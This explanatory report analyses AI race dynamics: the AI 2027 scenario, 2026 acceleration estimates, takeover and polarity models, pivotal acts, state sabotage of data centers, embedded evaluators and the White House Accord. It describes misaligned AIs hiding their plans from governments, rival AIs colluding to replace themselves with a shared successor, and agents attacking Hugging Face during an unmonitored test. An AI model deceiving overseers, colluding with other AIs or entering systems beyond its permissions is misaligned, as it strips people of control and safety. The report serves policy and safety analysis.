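In AI 2027, OpenBrain never gets far ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Its lead is two months in September 2027 and three in November, and OpenBrain's Agent-5 doesn't defeat DeepCent's AI. People lose because both countries' best systems are misaligned and neither government finds out in time. If DeepCent's AI had been loyal to its owners, it could have told them what Agent-5 was doing, and Agent-5's plan might have failed.

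Agent-5 also avoids an open coup in late 2027 because people could probably still switch it off. In the story, people therefore have several months to correct the problem, but officials have only circumstantial evidence and a strong reason to ignore it.

### How speed magnifies a lead

If research becomes ten times faster, six months bring as much progress as five years did before. A six-month lead could then put a developer a full generation of technology ahead, rather than giving it a slightly better product.

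| Pace of research | Progress in a 2-month lead, at the old pace | Progress in a 6-month lead, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times the old pace | 3.4 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 5 years |
| 50 times | 8.3 years | 25 years |

The gap also widens if the leader's AI is better at research. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic work 25-fold at OpenBrain and tenfold at DeepCent in August 2027. Each month, OpenBrain's lead therefore grows by what would be 15 months of algorithmic progress without AI.

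However, these figures cover only algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of earlier AI progress to better algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which AI researchers can't speed up as easily. If work on algorithms becomes ten times as fast, overall progress therefore becomes only about five times as fast, and a six-month lead is worth about two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

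Adding researchers also doesn't speed up progress proportionally. Agent-4's 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, making them equivalent to 15 million human researchers. They speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold because they have to wait for experiments, which need computer chips.

A lead may also shrink once the leader has found most of the improvements that exist. Suppose ordinary research would reach a hard limit after ten years. At 100 times that pace, the leader reaches the limit in 36.5 days, and a rival that started two months later at the same pace reaches it two months after the leader. The leader has an enormous advantage for a short time. Whether that is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on how quickly the leader can turn better software into power over the physical world.

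### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the story predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

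Their expectations then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

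In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. All of them now think AI will probably surpass a team of the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even in their fastest model. That is a good reason to take the new estimate seriously, but also to be careful with forecasts from the same model. The estimate also concerns one company, and a 1.7-fold speed-up is far below the 10-fold and 50-fold ones later in the story.

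In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trends to a record of 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in seven months as it previously did in four years.

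This speedup may not mean that AI has started to improve itself. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Two years of ordinary human research may have produced its gains all at once, which would make the earlier trend look too slow and the later one too fast. If the new trend held until November, loss fell by an average of about 0.045 a year from 2022, and the recent rate is 3.5 times that.

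The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. A backlog of delayed work would run out, whereas a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research could get stronger. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. OpenAI's record up to November isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

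Models can also improve with little change in loss. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by models that reason step by step before they answer. People can therefore speed up progress by finding a new method, even without AI doing the research.

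### Bottlenecks, and who can remove them

Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. According to METR's *Notes* (2026), Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from this figure that coding agents plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In February, Kwa used a simple model to forecast that 99% of AI research would be automated around 2032, much later than the forecasts from November.

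People also have to check the work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a news report on a study in which companies using coding agents wrote more code but didn't release more software, because human review took up the time the agents saved.

A reckless developer could remove the bottleneck of human review by letting AI approve its own work. Careful developers would then fall behind because they kept people in charge. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that AI must not improve itself repeatedly without human oversight. A chip shortage is harder to avoid, and it limits reckless and careful developers alike.

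Restraint can also leave valuable knowledge unused. Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can monitor them well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms. Someone who stole those algorithms, or a company that broke the agreement, could then catch up very quickly. They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn a current model into a superhuman AI researcher.

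### What the second-strongest AI could do

Vitalik Buterin expects slower progress than the AI 2027 scenario describes, but his main objection in *My response to AI 2027* is that the leading AI gains almost unlimited abilities while everyone else's defenses stay about where they were. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors by then.

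He applies the same reasoning to hacking and persuasion. Once everyone has superhuman tools for finding flaws in software, programmers can remove them before they release their code. People who face a highly persuasive AI could get advice from a slightly weaker one that is loyal to them. Not everybody would need this help, since the main decisions might depend on a limited number of politicians, officials and programmers.

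Buterin sets three conditions for defense to be realistic. The leading AI must not control all the local authorities that provide physical security, it must not be able to hack every defense at once, and it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He accepts that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

The story's own figures support him on industrial capacity. Its robot economy would double in about a year without outside trade. If two countries started with equal industry and followed that path three months apart, the later one would always have 84% of the earlier one's capacity, which is plenty for making filters and lamps. If industry doubled every month, the later country would have only 12.5%.

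The second-strongest AI also needs computing power, and a government might take it away. In the story, American officials consider seizing the data centers of OpenBrain's domestic competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. A government that did this to win a race could remove the systems best placed to check OpenBrain's AI, so Buterin thinks helping one trusted developer get far ahead may make people less safe.

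Getting air filters approved and funded is harder than making them. Factories can make millions, but building owners have to let someone install them, and governments have to pay for protection against an AI that seems helpful. In the story, both governments waive rules to build weapons and robots because each fears the other. Neither has a similar reason to rush the installation of air filters, and by 2028 both are taking advice from misaligned systems.

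The second-strongest AI must also be on people's side. In the story it isn't, and Buterin's reply gives little reason to think it would be. Defenders could use an older, weaker AI that they understand better, and it might be good enough to organize the production of filters. It would be much less useful against superhuman hacking or political manipulation, where the defender's AI has to be nearly as capable as the attacker's.

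### When one system survives and when several do

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of how large a lead has to be. They ask whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, which they call the *polarity problem*. In the model, the first AI to become capable enough attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second survives only if it has already finished its defense. One system is left if

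attack time < lag + defense time.

For example, if the second AI is 60 days behind the first, and an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defense about 3, the first AI almost certainly wins. If the second AI is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the chance that only one system is left drops to about 0.3%, allowing for some uncertainty in each number. If a defense takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first AI wins even with no lead.

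Scarce resources can help the defender. If an attack takes 100 days and a defense takes 50 but starts 51 days later, the attacker wins by one day. If both sides had fewer resources and needed 50% more time, but the lag stayed the same, the attack would take 150 days and the defense would be ready on day 126.

The same arithmetic shows why building defenses early matters. Suppose air-cleaning equipment takes 24 months to install and the defenders' AI is three months behind the attacker's. If the defenders wait for their AI before starting installation, people are safe only if the attack takes more than 27 months to prepare. If they start 18 months before their AI is ready, that minimum falls to nine months.

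An AI may also hesitate to attack if it can't tell whether it is ahead, since a stronger one might strike first. Each additional rival makes victory harder because the attacker has to beat them all, and rivals with different weaknesses require separate attacks. If an attack fails, the attacker might lose valuable trade. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AI systems less certain of one another's abilities and making failed attacks more damaging to the attacker.

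They assume that rival AIs won't settle their conflict by bargaining, because the stronger one could still gain by attacking after a deal. In *AI 2027*, two rival AIs survive long enough to reach an agreement, and they solve this problem by designing a new AI together and letting it replace them both. The agreement leaves people worse off.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively think that several systems are safer for people than one. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, so does a lone survivor, whereas a large population would include many aligned systems that could advocate for people or join coalitions. But if similar training gives every system the same flaw, there may be no aligned ones. People could also die as bystanders in a war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider their model a poor fit for a conflict between AI and humanity, which they expect to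 look more like a conventional war.

### If nobody can build it safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it makes little difference who builds a superintelligence first. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no team using anything like modern methods could build one without causing a catastrophe. Developers don't understand the inner workings of the AI systems they train, so they can suppress bad behavior without finding its cause.

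This claim is stronger than the weakest-link view. If they are right, each of the nine careful developers would be as dangerous as the tenth after building a superintelligence, and only deciding not to build one counts as restraint. Buterin's reply would also fail, because the second-strongest superintelligence would be no more loyal to people than the strongest.

One objection is that a reckless company is probably also too incompetent to get that far. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing played down flaws in a flight control system before two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Both companies remained giants in their industries. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even the most cautious AI companies are reckless by the standards of other industries.

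The examples show that a careless company can stay near the front, but the end of Cruise's robotaxi business shows that carelessness can also ruin a company. The argument, however, requires only one reckless company to be competent enough to keep up.

Another objection is that smaller failures would warn people in time. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease, for example, companies might argue that they needed to build better AI to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that risky research on making viruses more dangerous continued after COVID-19, even though scientists still debated whether a laboratory leak had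 started the pandemic.

They contrast this with the American space program. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers traced its probable causes and changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model without being able to explain the failure in such detail.

Their argument is strongest if AI goes quickly from easy to stop to impossible to stop. If that transition is long, some misaligned systems will probably try to gain power and fail, and people will learn more from those attempts than from the mistakes of a weak chatbot. OpenAI's agents left plenty of evidence in July 2026, and the company made real changes as a result. But the faster research gets, the shorter the transition becomes. At 50 times the old pace, progress that used to take two years takes about two weeks.

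### If every AI obeys its owner

Solving alignment would not necessarily remove the danger. Even if every advanced AI does exactly what its owner orders, as more people own one that can improve itself, someone may eventually order theirs to hide, build its own factories, make itself smarter and seize power. If whoever attacks first usually wins, even owners who would prefer peace have a reason to strike first. The first ruthless owner could therefore defeat many decent ones, even though their AI systems work perfectly.

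The risk of a takeover depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of taking over the world, and the chances are independent, five owners create a risk of 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years. With 500 owners, the risk is 39% in the first year. A few governments might therefore own such systems for some time without a takeover, but a world in which anyone could own one would be in serious danger.

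One reply is that this argument undermines itself, because if the first attack wins so easily, the first careful owner could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. But a successful attack can still be difficult and bloody, so careful owners may put it off until a ruthless one goes first. Preventing new projects for a few years is also easier than controlling the world forever.

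The history of nuclear weapons offers some hope, since nine states have them and none has used one in war since 1945. An owner who attacked might also face an alliance of all the others. But a nuclear state has territory that others can strike back at, and deterrence works less well against an attacker who can hide.

Obedient AI could also warn its owner that an attack would probably end in disaster, and help rivals find an agreement that leaves them all better off. That would stop an owner who had misjudged the risk, but not one who understood it and was willing to take it.

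The advantage of attacking first may also be smaller than this argument assumes. Biology probably favors the attacker, but other fields may not. An owner who has to build factories in secret also gives everyone else time to find them, though the other owners would need to keep looking and agree on what to do if they found something.

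## Proposals to stop a reckless project before it deploys

Finding a dangerous project early helps only if someone can stop it. Several people who accept much of the weakest-link view want to prevent a dangerous deployment rather than survive it, but disagree about who should prevent it.

| Proposal | Who acts | What they must find | How early | What has to be easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | The first careful developer | Every other project that is close to building a dangerous AI | Before any of them deploys it | Disabling other people's projects |
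| Mutual sabotage | Rival states | A project that could give one state overwhelming power, or escape its control | Before the AI is finished | Damaging data centers |
| Cooperative monitoring | Companies, outside evaluators and governments | Unsafe systems and practices at the companies that take part | Before the next stage of training or release | Checking whether developers keep their promises |

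### One careful developer stops everyone else

A *pivotal act* is a single large action that changes the world enough to put humanity on a safer path. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the first developer with a powerful AI it can trust uses it to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the specialized chips used to run AI. He says he would not choose this act, and uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

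In 2021, Yudkowsky expected a second developer to follow the first within about three months to two years. Both might be careful, but the technology would then reach less careful companies, intelligence agencies that steal code from one another, and eventually hobbyists. If each new developer had an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that the first ten all did so would be 11%. The leader's restraint would therefore only briefly delay an unrestricted deployment, unless the leader used that time to stop the others.

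One objection is that nobody wants a misaligned AI, so other developers might stop once they understood the danger or could get a safe system from the leading developer. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would be eager to build a dangerous AI because they would find it exciting or profitable and would not expect it to destroy the world.

He is also pessimistic about the act itself. An AI able to stop every other project would need dangerous abilities, and he doubts that anyone could learn to align it in the time available. A weaker AI would be easier to align but could not stop the others. The plan works only if

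time to align the AI + time to act < lead over the next reckless developer.

If the lead is about three months, as it was between the best closed and open-weight models in December 2026, the leader would have to do nearly all the alignment work in advance.

A successful pivotal act would make safety follow the best-shot rule, since one careful developer's success would protect everyone, however reckless the others were. It requires attack to be much easier than defense, because the leader has to disable projects all over the world whose owners may hide or protect them. If attack is that much easier, a reckless leader could take advantage of it too.

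Whether someone makes a mistaken attempt to stop a reckless project depends on the most overconfident developer rather than the best one, as in the unilateralist's curse. Such a mistake could itself cause the catastrophe.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that even planning a pivotal act does harm. A company has no legitimate authority to shut down other people's projects by force, so governments and rivals that learned of the plan would have reason to treat the company as a threat. They might attack it first or refuse to work with it on safety. Rivals that expected the company to disable their projects would also have a reason to race ahead. This harm could begin years before anyone had an AI that could carry out the plan.

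These objections would be weaker if the act were certain to work and disaster were certain without it. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is almost certain without the act but doubts the act would work, so on his view a developer has little reason to start the conflict.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through smaller acts. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

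Efforts to protect the ozone layer show how such a process can work. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage it. Emissions of one of them, CFC-11, began to rise again around 2012. Scientists announced the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Monitoring and pressure worked, but took about seven years. That delay was tolerable because each year's emissions did only a small part of the total damage, whereas a dangerous AI might not do its damage so gradually.

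### States that threaten sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They accept most of the weakest-link view, writing that if just one powerful AI system gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control".

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects what amounts to a national pivotal act, a "Manhattan Project" in which the United States would build superintelligence at a desert compound and use it to dominate the world. The paper argues that satellites would see the site and that China would not wait to find out whether the project succeeded. China would have reason to sabotage it either way, since a success could let the United States dominate China and a failure could leave an uncontrolled AI threatening everyone.

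Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a state trying to gain overwhelming power through AI already faces the threat that its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They think states should use this threat deliberately to deter one another, and they call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with mild steps.

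| Step | Examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages or hacking their phones | Perhaps nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model during training, or making chips fail more often | A training run that goes badly, as some do by accident |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a data center's cooling or power | Sudden damage with an obvious cause |
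| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | Destruction and possibly deaths |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centers, or threatening unrelated targets | Something close to war |

Hendrycks and colleagues want a deterrent because they worry that officials afraid of losing a race to a rival might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI. That is over 30,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when he put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

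Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on data centers being easier to attack than to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. The paper also proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

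Better computer security could undermine this arrangement. According to the authors, one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. If AI helps programmers remove such flaws, spying becomes harder. The authors also want developers to protect their models from terrorists and thieves, but many of those protections would also make it harder for rival states to spy on a country's AI projects.

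### Hidden projects and unclear red lines

One objection to MAIM is that a state may not discover a secret project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find large undeclared data centers easily, and spies to learn much of the rest. Satellites can show that a data center exists, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model.

Time is also short if AI speeds up research. If research ran ten times as fast, a project would make progress that used to take more than three years while spies took three months to notice it and their government took another month to decide what to do.

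Another objection is that states may not agree on when sabotage is justified. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. The most natural limit is the point at which AI does all of the research on new AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this an *intelligence recursion* and distinguishes it from research in which AI only helps. But AI already does a growing share of the work, and two rivals could easily disagree about when people's remaining part had become a formality.

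Suppose that one of 100 large data centers houses a dangerous project. Spies recognize it 90% of the time, but mistake each ordinary data center for a dangerous one 5% of the time. On average, they will raise about five false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so only about 15% of alarms will be correct. A government that sabotaged every site they flagged would mostly damage ordinary services.

The authors respond that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a site and report only whether it was building a dangerous model, without revealing any secrets. If inspections cut false alarms from 5% to 0.5%, about 65% of alarms in the example would be correct, a large improvement. But states would have to trust the inspectors, and the authors call the idea speculative.

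Critics also fear that sabotage could start a war. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another which steps they might take, improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles, and build data centers far from cities. They also point out that a sabotaged training run can look like an accidental failure. This lowers the risk of retaliation, but a state that blames bad luck will not be deterred from trying again.

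The historical evidence that rivals will act is mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a larger program in secret. The Stuxnet worm, which has been cited as a model of covert sabotage, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them.

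Sabotage also has to succeed at several stages. If a state has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous project in time, an 80% chance of deciding to act and an 80% chance of doing enough damage, it stops the project only 51% of the time. That might deter a cautious government, but one that thinks it will otherwise lose everything may accept those odds.

Developers could make sabotage harder by spreading their computing over many sites. An attack on one data center would then only slow the work, and a rival would have to find dozens of smaller ones to stop it. Inspections have also been proposed for a far future when AI development is less centralized, but without an explanation of how inspectors would find every site. At present, spreading out is difficult because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips with fast connections between them. It will become easier if developers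 learn to manage with fewer chips or slower connections.

Deterrence does little to prevent carelessness. OpenAI was slow to realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign government probably would not have noticed sooner. A threat to punish bids for world domination also gives a company little reason to read its alerts more carefully.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary pause in AI development to fail, because armies want the abilities a pause would prevent and nobody could verify that rivals were complying. The plan Amodei proposed after the Hugging Face attack starts with verification. First, every leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they let AI advance without adequate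 checks. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The steps need not happen strictly in this order. Amodei wants to give companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm that it is, without halting progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Current models are far more useful for this research, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

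Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In October it announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack, had received such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

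Embedded evaluators can see how a company trains its models and whether staff follow its safety rules, which spies and satellites cannot easily find out. They could also have helped before the July attack, when OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but did not stop the tests. Evaluators who can publish their findings are harder to ignore than employees, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about security went unheeded for months before the attack.

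But evaluators can't order a company to stop. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. Even legal powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings on the bank but had not made it fix the problems in time.

Evaluators at two companies also learn nothing about what a third company is doing. If careful companies slow down alone, they can delay the date when anyone first reaches a given level of ability by at most the length of their lead, unless their slowdown also holds back developers who copy them. Suppose other developers are three months behind and keep their usual pace. They catch up in six months if the leaders halve their pace, and in 15 months if the leaders slow by 20%. Either way, they reach any given level three months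 after the leaders would have reached it at full speed.

That is far short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown needs several frontier laboratories in several countries. The second step could bring in American and European companies, although Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination raise legal difficulties and need government support. Without the third step, Chinese developers could continue at full speed.

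### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies agreed in August 2026 to a framework that lets the government review their most advanced models. Officials kept the details from the public, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers examine or what would happen if they found a danger.

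On September 29, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to control their models better, have outside auditors check the controls, and set up board committees to read their reports. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

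The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed on several with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
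| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls are meant to address the kind of failure that occurred in July. The White House says the controls should monitor models' alignment and ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors with enough access could find an unmonitored test like OpenAI's.

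However, Stan points out that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire one on December 31 and meet the deadline without an audit. Amodei's warning about a persistent botnet covers a period that begins around March 2027, so a six-month audit could come too late. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meetings.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced way to enforce it. Trump expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI, but catching them after a catastrophe would not prevent it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

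Many important developers are also outside the Accord. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Two months later, Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo. No Chinese company signed either, including Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Accord might still influence these companies if customers or investors come to expect audits, but it doesn't give evaluators access to them.

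### Who can build a model and who can run one

All three proposals are easier to apply to the people who build the most advanced models than to the people who run them. Perhaps one or two dozen companies can train a model near the frontier, but far more people can run one once its developer has published the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, fits in the memory of 16 advanced chips with 192 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, renting all 16 costs about $1,500 a day.

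| | Training a frontier model | Running a downloaded one |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in round numbers | 100,000 | 16 |
| Electricity, at 1.3 kilowatts per chip | 130 megawatts | 21 kilowatts |
| Who could afford it | One or two dozen companies | Tens of thousands of organizations and many individuals |
| What a satellite could see | A large data center and its power supply | Nothing unusual |

A saboteur or an inspector could conceivably watch 20 developers, but not everyone who can spend $1,500. Stopping an open-weight model therefore means acting before its developer publishes the weights. An agreement among 19 of the 20 would leave the last developer free to publish, and anyone could then download a model as capable as those the others had held back.

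Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that mutual sabotage will not stop terrorists, who may have no data center to attack and may not care about retaliation. They therefore also propose *nonproliferation*, which means keeping terrorists from getting dangerous models and the chips needed to run them. Sellers of advanced chips would need licenses and would report each resale, and officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there.

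Chips could also help show where they are. A trusted computer sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 300 kilometers away. Network delays can make it seem farther away but not nearer, and measurements from several places narrow down its location. Existing chips may be able to do this after a software update, though a smuggler would try to avoid installing it.

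Such checks could make it much harder to smuggle the thousands of chips needed for a large training project. They would be less useful against someone who needs only 16 chips and can rent them in a lawful data center, because those chips are where they should be. The rental company would instead have to check who the customer was and perhaps what they were running.

Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed a much stricter rule as part of a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without being monitored. That limit is low enough to cover most people who wanted to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own hardware. But governments would have to monitor many thousands of ordinary companies and universities, and almost every country would have to enforce the rule, since customers can rent chips abroad.
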